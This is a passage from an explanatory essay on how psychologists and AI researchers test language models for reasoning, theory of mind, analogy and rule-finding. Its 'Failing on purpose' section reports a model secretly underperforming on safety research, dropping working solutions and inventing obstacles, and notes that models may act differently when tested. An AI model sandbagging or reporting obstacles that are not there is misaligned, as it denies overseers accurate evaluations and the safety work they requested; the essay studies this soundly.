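The second experiment removed the words that expressed an order. GPT-4o saw two words at a time, chose one, and was told whether its choice was correct. If the words are labelled A to G, A was correct against B, B against C, and so on. The researchers trained the model for 60 rounds, then tested it on new pairs such as B and F. They left out A and G because A had always been correct and G always wrong, so a subject could choose between those two without working out the order.

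| Task | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals from largest to smallest | 97% |
| Meaningless strings | 92% |
| Animals in the reverse order | 78% |
| Words learned from feedback | 40% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the researchers treat the last result as roughly chance. They conclude that GPT-4o had no general ability to make transitive inferences. The drop from 97 to 78 per cent supports this conclusion, because real-world facts, such as mice being smaller than elephants, should not affect someone who reasons only from the statements provided.

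The conclusion is still a little too strong. Seven items make 21 pairs, and the prompt stated the answers to six. A model that repeated those six and guessed the rest would average about 64 per cent, so 92 per cent on meaningless strings requires some inference. In the feedback task, the subject also has to guess that the items have an order at all, because A can win against B and B against C without A winning against C, as in rock, paper, scissors. GPT-4o could often use an order it had been told about, but did not find one itself.

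In the first experiment, the model did better on pairs far apart in the chain than on pairs close together, as people, pigeons and monkeys do. If it had worked through the statements one at a time, distant pairs should have been harder, since they need more steps. The pattern suggests it used something more like a rough estimate of each item's place in the chain, though two systems can make similar errors for different reasons.

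### What does Sam think is in the bag?

The longest dispute over psychological tests of language models concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Psychologists commonly test it in children with stories in which a character believes something false. To answer correctly, the child has to say what the character thinks rather than what the child knows to be true. Most children begin to succeed at around age four.

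In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported that recent language models could pass such tests. In one of his stories, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag and can't see what is inside, but she reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that Sam believed the bag contained chocolate.

Later that month Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, published *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He changed the story so that the bag was made of transparent plastic. Sam could now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag contained chocolate. It made the same mistake when Sam could not read the label, and even when she had filled the bag with popcorn herself.

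A model that keeps track of what Sam knows and a model that has learned to repeat a misleading label give the same answer to the original story. They give different answers to Ullman's versions, and GPT-3.5 answered as the label-repeating model would. Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a good average score, because somebody who understands beliefs would not be confused by a transparent bag. This is reasonable if the changes are as trivial as they look, but people make careless mistakes too, so the fairest comparison is with people who answer the same altered questions.

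Kosinski made his test much stricter before publishing it in 2024 as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*. Each of his 40 tasks now had eight versions, including stories in which the character's belief was true and copies of every story with the contents and label swapped. A model had to get all eight right to pass the task. A model that guessed between two answers each time would pass about one task in 256, and one that always repeated the label would fail whenever the character knew the label was wrong. GPT-3.5 passed 20 per cent of the tasks. GPT-4 passed 75 per cent, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-olds, and a single rule about labels could not explain that result.

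James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but badly on stories about social blunders. In a typical story, a woman has just bought new curtains, and a visitor tells her that they are horrible and that she should replace them. The question is whether the visitor knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 tended to answer that there was not enough information. LLaMA2, a model from Meta, correctly answered that the visitor did not know, and scored higher than people on these stories.

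The ranking changed once the researchers added controls. They rewrote the stories so that in some of them the speaker probably did know. LLaMA2 still answered that the speaker didn't, so its high score came largely from a habit of attributing ignorance. GPT-4 usually chose correctly when the researchers asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not, instead of asking for a definite answer. The original scores were therefore misleading about which model understood the blunders.

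In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024), Zhiqiang Pi and colleagues, including Jones and Bergen from the San Diego Turing test experiments, changed the transparent bag story a little at a time to find out why models failed on it. A model might fail because it can't reason about beliefs, or because it doesn't realise that a person who looks at a transparent bag will recognise what is inside. The researchers found that models often failed for the second reason, and concluded that the models did more than match patterns but still lacked the reliable understanding of other minds that people have.

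Ullman, Jennifer Hu and Felix Sosa later argued in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that the two sides often disagree about what they are looking for. Some want to know whether a model behaves as people do, and others whether it computes its answers in a similar way. Kosinski's scores are good evidence of how GPT-4 behaves on short stories of this kind. They are weaker evidence that it would keep track of what several people know through a long negotiation, and they provide little evidence about whether it does so as people do.

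### An alphabet in the wrong order

The dispute about analogies began in the same year. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of the analogy tests they used. One type of problem used strings of letters. For example, if abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to? The usual answer is pqrt, because the last letter moves forward by one.

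Mitchell and Martha Lewis suspected that GPT-3 was relying on having seen the ordinary alphabet so often. They gave people and several GPT models the same kind of problem with an invented alphabet, which they printed in the question. If t and u swap places, for example, u comes straight after s, and the answer to the problem above becomes pqru. In other versions, symbols such as % and & replaced the letters. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse.

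Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that these problems test counting as well as analogy. To find the next letter in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to locate a letter in a list and count along from it, and language models of the time were known to be bad at counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run a short computer program to do the counting, it solved such problems about as well as people did. GPT-4 still had to work out what to count and why, so the result is good evidence that it had found the analogy.

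Lewis and Mitchell had anticipated part of this reply. They had separately asked the models which letter came before or after a given one in the invented alphabets, and the models could usually answer. Difficulty with counting is therefore a less convincing explanation for failures on problems that require a single step, though a model may manage a step on its own and still lose track of it within a larger problem.

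Some of Lewis and Mitchell's other results also have nothing to do with counting. In one test, the solver reads a short story and picks which of two others has a more similar underlying plot. The order of the two options affected the GPT models' choices, but did not affect people's in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell also altered a set of number puzzles in two ways, and the models had trouble with only one of the changes. The models seem to have had some ability to find analogies, but it was much less dependable than their original scores suggested.

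GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so their failures on altered problems are no reason to expect a model released in 2026 to fail too. Success on the same problems would not prove much either, because the transparent bag problem is now nearly as famous as the original and its correct answer has been on the internet since 2023. A useful test of a current model needs new alterations and a comparison group of people who attempt the same versions. Each time a model passes a new set of problems designed to expose a particular shortcut, that shortcut becomes a less plausible explanation of its success.

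### Right answers from the wrong rule

Another way to check a right answer is to ask for the rule behind it. Mitchell's group did this in 2025 with newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and versions of Claude and Gemini. They used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a benchmark on which o3 had scored highly. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle centres on a simple idea, such as inside and outside or horizontal and vertical.

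The researchers asked people and models for both the finished grid and a description of the rule. When people produced the right grid, they also stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for the models. For the models' other correct grids, the stated rule either did not fit the examples or fitted them without using the intended idea. On a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, for example, o3 gave a rule that described the examples wrongly but happened to produce the correct grid.

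If a person and a model each solved 80 puzzles out of 100, the person would have named the intended rule in about 72 of them and the model in about 56. Anyone who saw only the grids would consider the two equally good. Their scores would probably differ on new puzzles about the same idea, because a rule that depends on accidental features of one puzzle is unlikely to work on the next.

A solver asked to explain its answer may describe a rule it didn't use. Mitchell's group therefore compared the rules with the grids and found that a model's rule nearly always described the grid it had produced, including when both were wrong. This makes it more likely that the rule played a part in producing the answer, although a model could still work out a grid in one way and describe it in another.

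The comparison with people was not quite equal, because people saw colours whereas the models received each colour as a number from 0 to 9. Some of the models' odd rules were about these numbers, as when Gemini treated their numerical properties as part of the puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes. People could not have made that mistake, but might have if given tables of digits. A rule that fits all the examples is also a legitimate solution, even if the puzzle's designer had another in mind.

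When the models received the puzzles as pictures, they solved far fewer. Sometimes a model stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid because it had misjudged something like the size of the picture. A score based on finished grids would count this as a failure to find the rule.

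## When a model fails a test, does it lack the ability?

A model that states the right rule and then draws the wrong grid has found the rule but still fails the puzzle. Cognitive scientists describe such cases using the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, which is what a system knows or is able to do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. As Firestone explains in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), native English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday", though they know the past tense of "swim". They also get lost in long sentences with several nested clauses because they run out of memory, though they know the grammar. An English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin, by contrast, does lack the knowledge.

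Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to success as well as failure. A student can do well on a test by cheating, or do badly by panicking despite knowing the subject. So failure does not prove that an ability is missing, just as success does not prove that it is present. Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers readily question a model's successes but usually accept its failures as evidence that it lacks the ability.

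### Babies, dogs and a chimpanzee

The psychologist Jean Piaget found that babies younger than about nine months don't search for a toy after someone covers it with a cloth. He concluded that they don't understand that hidden objects still exist. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts that many later psychologists disagreed. A baby might know that the toy is there but forget about it, or might lack the coordination to uncover and grasp it.

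Psychologists can check such explanations with a test that avoids the suspected obstacle. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but this could be because they have poor control of their hands. Experimenters therefore put on puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The babies looked longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them. Looking times also need careful interpretation, but they don't depend on how well a baby can use its hands.

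Dogs had a similar problem with a harder version of Piaget's test, in which the experimenter hides a reward in a container, moves the container out of sight and leaves the reward somewhere else. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz write in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* that dogs did badly because the container distracted them, and that other tests suggest they can keep track of hidden objects.

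Sometimes an animal or machine still fails a test after researchers remove an obstacle to passing it. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but they also lack the vocal tract for speech. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language and not just the means of expressing it.

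### Fair comparisons between people and machines

Firestone argues that researchers should take the same care with machines. He wrote mainly about neural networks that label pictures, which can make mistakes no person would make. For example, someone can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that people see no difference, yet a network labels it a dog. Many researchers took such mistakes as proof that networks and people process images in completely different ways.

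But a network receives every detail in the image file, whereas a person sees the picture on a screen and through an imperfect eye. One team therefore looked for alterations that would still fool networks after the image passed through a model of the human retina. The alterations that worked gave the cat visibly doglike features, and people who saw the picture briefly also took it for a dog. At least some of the difference between people and networks therefore came from the eye, not from how the mind processes what the eye sends it.

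Experimenters can also test people under a machine's restrictions. Networks had confidently labelled a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", but their fixed list of labels did not include "some grey bars". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on that list, the people picked the network's answer more often than chance.

In other cases a fair test needs different materials for people and machines. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph, but below a certain size their accuracy drops suddenly. Networks tested on the same pieces got worse gradually, which suggested that they recognised things differently. However, the researchers had chosen the pieces by testing people. When another team chose pieces by testing networks, the networks' accuracy also dropped suddenly.

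Some differences remain under fairer conditions. Nine networks learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Their success with enclosure showed that they could handle this kind of picture and answer, so the format did not cause the failure. Firestone accepts this as a deeper difference. According to a later review, *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, it was still unclear how many of the known differences between networks and human vision were real and how many came from unfair tests.

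### Asking a model about grammar

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested the same knowledge of grammar in two ways. The first was to compare the probabilities a model gives to two sentences. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, so researchers can calculate the probability it gives to a whole sentence. A model that has picked up English grammar should give "Rachelle had bought that chair" a higher probability than "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The second was to ask the model which sentence was more grammatical and have it answer "1" or "2".

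The study tested 13 models with one billion to 70 billion parameters. The models generally did better when judged by the probabilities they gave to sentences than when asked about them, where some scored hardly better than chance. To answer the question, a model has to work out what it is being asked and connect each sentence with a number, and neither skill is part of knowing that "that chairs" is wrong. Psychologists call such extra requirements task demands. These differ from difficulty. Larger numbers make a sum harder, whereas turning the sum into a story adds a demand because the solver now has to read.

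Hu and Frank predicted that task demands would hurt weaker models most, as they hurt younger children most. The gap between the two methods tended to shrink as models got larger, though in two of the five model families it stayed about the same for grammar. A researcher who had only asked questions would therefore have underestimated what the smaller models had learned. The result doesn't show that current chatbots know much more grammar than they can report, because none of the models tested had received further training to follow instructions.

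A model may also fail a test because it had less preparation than the people it is compared with. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues reported that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. In "The dogs that the man feeds are asleep", for example, "are" belongs with "dogs", although "man" is nearer. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. Millière and Rathkopf report that when he added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

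The original comparison was unfair whether practice teaches the skill or only explains the task, because people had practised and the models had not. A handful of examples is unlikely to teach a model how English clauses fit together if it had learned nothing about this from its training text.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which newspapers reported as evidence that AI could not really reason. The study tested reasoning models, language models that write out long working before they answer, on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each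 extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, solved small puzzles but almost never solved large ones. They wrote more working as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the point where their accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of space left. Giving them a step-by-step method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

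*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely with the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, yet the study counted failures on such puzzles against the models. Lawsen also argued that models cut their answers short to avoid very long lists of moves. One had written that the pattern continued but that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. When he asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

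The table gives the length of a full answer, using Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens (words or parts of words) per move. The last column shows how often a solver would get every move right if it had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake on each move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
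| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

Shojaee and colleagues allowed up to 64,000 tokens. The limit therefore explains why no model could list the moves for 15 disks, but not why most failed by nine, as Lawsen acknowledged. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the largest towers and the impossible river crossings. They pointed out that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came after about 40 moves, long before the solution would be complete. The models they tested also did badly on a river crossing with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves.

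Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested these explanations on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request, so that it never had to write a long answer. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so a shortage of space could not fully explain the failures on this puzzle. On solvable river crossings, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, which showed that the supposed collapse on large crossings had come from setting puzzles with no solution. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

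Giving the models a method would have helped if their problem had been finding one. Since it did not, the problem was more likely in carrying the method out. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain how this could happen without any collapse of reasoning. At each step of a repetitive task, a model has to pick out the few earlier tokens that matter from many similar ones. It does this slightly inaccurately, and the inaccuracies build up over a long text until they tip the model into a wrong answer. In one simple case, their formula becomes

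accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

where *c* is the length of the task and *r* is a measure of the noise. If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98 per cent at length 50, 63 per cent at length 100 and 22 per cent at length 200. The model works in the same way throughout, but its results stay nearly perfect for a while and then fall quickly. Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely on one task.

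Newer models have shown similar drops. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and found that accuracy fell abruptly beyond a certain puzzle size. They had assumed that genuine reasoning would decline gradually and pattern matching would fail suddenly. But the last column of the table falls from 77 to 2 per cent with four more disks, even though the solver is equally reliable on every move. An abrupt fall therefore can't show whether a model is reasoning or matching patterns.

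One of Apple's results is harder to explain by accumulated mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed within 50 moves with twelve. If it had followed one method and made only occasional mistakes, a taller tower should not have made it fail sooner. It may have used different methods for different sizes, or lost track of the disks more easily when there were more of them.

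Shojaee and colleagues rejected the use of programs for the same reason a teacher might ban software from a calculus exam. The ban makes sense if the aim is to test exact working by hand. But keeping track of hundreds of moves is only one part of what people mean by reasoning, and someone who loses count at move 40 may still understand the puzzle. Conversely, a model could pass Lawsen's test without understanding the puzzle, because many textbooks contain programs for the Tower of Hanoi and the model could have memorised one. A better test would change the rules of the puzzle and then ask for a program, so that the model would have to work out a new method but not carry it out by hand.

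### Can an excuse always be found?

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "anthropocentric bias" for judging models by human standards without a good reason. One form is assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability. A model may instead fail because of a task demand, as in Hu and Frank's experiment, or too little computation. One experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of internal processing, it ranked the wrong answer, "jars", above the right one, "glow sticks". After more rounds, it ranked "glow sticks" higher. Interference can also cause failures. Researchers have found small networks that had learned a general method for a kind of addition but still made mistakes because answers they had memorised earlier interfered with it.

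The other form of the bias is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. They argue that a model can add if it has a general method that works on new numbers, however strange the method looks. They would not say this of a table of memorised sums, which fails on any sum it doesn't contain.

Critics may also compare models with people who never make mistakes. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for measuring other minds against an exaggerated view of human ability. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) remind critics who point to a model's elementary errors that people fall for many fallacies and illusions too. The fairest response is to give people the same test. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that if people's mistakes reveal more about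 their competence than linguists usually assume, researchers should count those mistakes too, and not simply excuse the models' mistakes.

The danger is that someone can explain away any failure, as von Osten did for Hans. Defining competence as what a system could do under ideal conditions makes this easier, because a defender can keep improving the conditions until the system succeeds, possibly with so much help that the system itself contributes nothing.

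Researchers can test an excuse for a model's failure if it specifies a particular obstacle and what should happen when they remove it. Voudouris and colleagues give an example from arithmetic. Models often read a long number in chunks of several digits, and the chunks in two numbers may not line up for addition. If this misalignment causes the errors, dividing the digits into chunks from the right should reduce them, and it does. The excuse that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long was also testable, but Gemini still failed when it had to write only a few moves at a time.

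A change that removes an obstacle must not also supply the ability being tested. Letting a model use a calculator is reasonable in a test of whether it can set up a problem, but not in a test of arithmetic. The dispute over analogies in invented alphabets raised the same problem, because counting letters could be either an unrelated demand or part of the task. Researchers therefore need to decide what they are measuring before they see the results, as construct validity also requires. It helps if the explanation for a failure leads to a further prediction, as when Hu and Frank predicted that the demands would hurt small models more than large ones. The question is simpler for people who want to use a model for a job, because an ability is useful to them only if they can get the model to show it.

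### Failing on purpose

Most of these explanations assume that the subject is trying to succeed. Psychologists have allowed for animals that don't care about a task, and Block's definition of intelligence allowed for an intelligent being that had decided to act stupid. But until recently, people who tested machines had little reason to worry about deliberate failure.

OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16 per cent of graded items when OpenAI framed the work as research on AI capabilities, but about 10 per cent when the work was framed as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference. The shortfall was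 associated with GPT-6 Astra's ethical doubts about the work, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

Someone who had seen only the safety tasks could have underestimated GPT-6 Astra's abilities. Lack of ability is a poor explanation for the gap, because the tasks were matched and differed only in their stated purpose. The comparison is a control experiment like Pfungst's, but it tests an explanation of failure rather than success.

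Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently from how they would in ordinary use, so a score could be too high or too low as a guide to what they will do later. If a model does well on a task it could not have memorised, the result still shows that it can do the task, but not that it will do so when nobody is testing it. A low score is harder to interpret, because it doesn't show the limit of the model's ability unless the testers have good reason to think that the model was trying. Changing the stated purpose of the test can reveal a model that holds back on one kind of work, but not one that holds back equally on everything.

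## What evidence would show how a model reaches its answers?

A model that deliberately holds back on every task gives the same answers as a model that can do no better, and a memorised right answer looks the same as one the model has worked out. Both are examples of underdetermination, where the same behaviour fits more than one explanation. Harnad hoped to reduce it with more demanding tests. Psychologists have always faced this problem, since nobody can watch another person's thoughts. People who study language models have an advantage, because anyone with access to a model's files can read every number in the network and change some of them to see the effect.

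### Two adding machines

Two machines could add whole numbers in different ways. One might look up each answer in a table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, which takes 10,000 entries. The other might store only the 100 sums of single digits and work as children do on paper, adding the units, carrying a one if necessary and then adding the tens. Both would give 85 for 47 + 38. If an examiner sets only sums that are in the table, both machines will score 100 per cent however many questions they answer, so the examiner can tell them apart only by making other observations.

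| What the examiner looks at | Machine with a table | Machine that carries |
|---|---|---|
| A longer sum, 347 + 285 | No answer | 632 |
| The time taken | The same for every sum | Longer for longer numbers |
| Mistakes after a fault | With one bad entry, it gets 47 + 38 wrong but 38 + 47 right | If it stops carrying from units to tens, it gets 45 per cent of two-digit sums wrong, each too low by ten |

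The examiner can discover all this without opening either machine, but not by counting right answers to familiar sums.

The vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that fully explaining an information-processing system requires three levels of description. The computational level covers what the system works out, so two machines that both add numbers are alike at this level. The algorithmic level covers the method, so the machines differ here if only one of them adds by carrying digits. The implementational level covers the physical parts, and a machine that carries digits could be built from brass wheels or silicon chips. McClamrock (*Marr's Three Levels*, 1991) finds the scheme promising but misleading in some ways, and notes that others name the levels differently, for example as content, form and medium.

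Language models are unusual because engineers can record everything that happens at the lowest level and still know little about how the model reaches its answers. They can print out all the numbers in a network, but reading a trillion numbers doesn't reveal how the network does addition.

### Measuring a process nobody can see

Psychologists' best-known success in using behaviour to infer how people solve a problem is an experiment in which people compared block figures at different angles. In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed each of eight adults 1,600 pairs of drawings. Each figure was an arm of ten cubes with three right-angled bends. When the two shapes differed, they were always mirror images, so people had to compare the whole shapes and couldn't rely on a single distinctive feature.

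People were right 96.8 per cent of the time. They took about one second when the figures had the same orientation and four to six seconds, depending on the person, when they differed by 180 degrees. For all eight people, the time rose in a straight line as the angle increased. Figures turned in depth took no longer than figures turned flat on the page, even though turning a figure in depth changes the drawing a great deal. Anyone comparing the flat drawings should have found the turns in depth harder, so people seemed to be working with solid shapes.

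A straight line doesn't prove that anything rotates, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation* describes a rival explanation from Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter, who tracked people's eyes during the task. They argued that people look back and forth between the pictures more often when the angle is larger, and that these eye movements account for the extra time. In 1973 Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed people a single tilted letter and asked whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. With no second picture to look back at, people still took longer the further the letter was from upright, though the line was less straight.

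In some of her later experiments, Cooper told people to imagine shapes turning. This tied their response times more closely to conscious imagery, but people might have been producing the delays they thought she wanted. That explanation works less well for the earlier experiments, because they had not mentioned imagery. According to the encyclopedia, the case for mental rotation is powerful because each rival explanation fits only some of the experiments.

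The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this kind of comparison "relative complexity evidence". According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, he considered it the main evidence for choosing between rival programs that produce the same final behaviour. A theory of how people reach their answers has to predict which problems take more work, as well as which answers people give.

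### Could another theory always fit?

By the late 1970s psychologists disagreed about what people were rotating. Some thought a mental image was like a picture, with its parts laid out in space. Others thought it was a description in an abstract code. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behaviour, including response times, could never decide between them. An experiment always tests a form of representation together with some processes that use it, so a theorist can compensate for a different representation by changing the processes.

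He supported this with a proof. Suppose that a picture theory turns one internal state, *x*, into another by a process *T*. Suppose also that a rule *f* translates every picture into a description and can be reversed without losing anything. A description theory can then use this process, *T\**:

*T\**(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*T*(*x*))

It turns the description of the old picture into the description of the new one. If each step takes the same time in both theories, the theories predict the same responses at the same times.

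Anderson applied this to the tilted letters. In his picture theory, the letter R is a grid of filled and empty squares that turns a few degrees at a time until it is upright. In his description theory, R is a list of lines, lengths and angles, and only the number for its tilt changes, also by a few degrees at a time. Supporters of pictures had objected that a description could turn upside down in one step, by exchanging left and right, so there was no reason for it to change gradually. Anderson replied that a computer can turn a grid by 180 degrees as easily as by 10. Gradual turning is therefore an extra assumption in both theories.

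Hayes-Roth (1978) replied in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that the theorem didn't support Anderson's conclusions. He rejected the assumption that a reversible translation connects the states of rival theories, and argued that different representations can lead to qualitatively different performance. Noam Chomsky had long been less worried by such problems, since a physicist's evidence is always compatible with some theory that nobody has thought of yet, and physicists still believe in the things their best theories describe.

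Anderson thought experiments were still worth doing despite his result, because most theories make different predictions, and an experiment that refutes one theory also refutes every theory equivalent to it. He also accepted that scientists could prefer the simpler theory, and that they could settle the question if they could open the brain and see whether it was working with pictures or descriptions. He thought they were unlikely to find such direct evidence.

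Anderson's proof has limited bearing on the two adding machines, because in his proof the imitating theory goes through steps that match the original's one by one. The two theories differ roughly as a sum in Roman numerals differs from the same sum in ordinary ones, and Anderson himself agreed that the distinction between them then becomes almost meaningless. The table machine does not imitate the carrying machine in this way, because nothing in it corresponds to carrying a one. Its builder could add artificial delays and more entries to pass each new test, but a table for ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰ entries. Behaviour may therefore not show the format in which a system stores its information, but it may still provide good evidence of whether the system calculates answers or looks them up.

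### Does AI evaluation need a cognitive revolution?

Konigsberg argues that the people who evaluate AI are where psychologists were before they gave up behaviourism. He writes that different mechanisms could have produced any given output, including reasoning, recall, shortcuts and processes that nobody has described yet. Someone who sees only the output can't tell which one produced it. Since only some of these mechanisms would justify calling the system intelligent, the evaluator can't tell whether it is. He therefore thinks better benchmarks won't help.

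The history he tells supports a narrower conclusion, because the psychologists who replaced the behaviourists also worked largely from inputs and outputs. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a drawing of an imaginary creature called a "wug", then a drawing of two. The children said "wugs", a word they could not have heard before, so they must have applied a rule.

Two years later George Sperling showed people twelve letters in three rows for a twentieth of a second. They could report only four or five. Sperling then tried sounding a tone after the letters had disappeared, to tell people which row to report. If the tone came at once, they could name nearly all the letters in that row. They had not known which row he would ask for, so nearly all twelve letters must still have been available. If the tone came later, they did worse. The results fitted a memory that holds a great deal but fades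 within a fraction of a second. The tone would not have helped if people had no such memory, and its timing would not have mattered if the memory were permanent.

Konigsberg acknowledges that psychologists inferred mental processes from response times and errors without waiting for brain scans. His main example of how to go beyond behaviour in AI is also a behavioural experiment. Researchers added an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems and examined only the models' answers. The accuracy of GPT-3.5 and other models fell, in some conditions by more than 20 percentage points. His argument is therefore strong against treating a single accuracy score as proof of reasoning, but much weaker against behavioural evidence in general.

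His practical proposals fit this narrower target. He wants researchers to design tests in which a system that reasons would get different questions wrong from one that remembers answers. He also suggests tracking a model's abilities throughout training, because sudden improvements or temporary setbacks may indicate a change of method.

Response times are less useful with language models than with people, because a model does much the same amount of calculation for each word it writes. Patterns of error, however, can be very informative. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a weakness called the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned in training who a celebrity's parent is may be unable to name the celebrity when given the parent. The model can easily reverse the fact if it is in the prompt, so the weakness must lie in how training stores the fact rather than in an inability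 to reverse the relation. Similarly, the table machine with a bad entry got 47 + 38 wrong but 38 + 47 right.

The same book reports that GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple code correctly 51 per cent of the time when the message was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent of the time when it was an unlikely one. Someone who just followed the decoding rule would do equally well on both. GPT-4 evidently relied partly on what people usually write. Newer models that write out their reasoning do much better, but they still find likely sentences easier.

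Konigsberg notes that psychologists already knew that people think and only had to find out how. Researchers studying a neural network have to find out what it computes, and they have the added difficulty of deciding whether that computation deserves to be called reasoning.

### Centaur: prediction without explanation?

A model may predict what people will do very well without explaining how they do it. This is the main complaint against Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychological experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues rewrote 160 experiments as text, including gambling, memory and categorisation tasks, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then further trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and what that person had already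 done.

They tested Centaur on people whose choices they had kept out of the training data, and compared it with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The table gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model assigned to the choices people made, calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' models |
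|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar type of task, with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |

Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments it had trained on. Binz and colleagues also tested it on economic games in which people had tried to predict another player's moves. Like the people, Centaur predicted the moves of human players more accurately (64 per cent correct) than those of artificial players with matching statistics (35 per cent).

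Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, praise the collection of data but see Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. They argue that a theory of the mind has to rule some things out. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or to recall events more easily as time passes, but a network like Centaur could learn to predict data with those patterns. If it would have fitted the opposite results just as well, its success doesn't explain why people behave as they do. The economic games don't answer this objection, because Centaur had learned from human choices and might have predicted the artificial player if it had learned from that player's choices instead.

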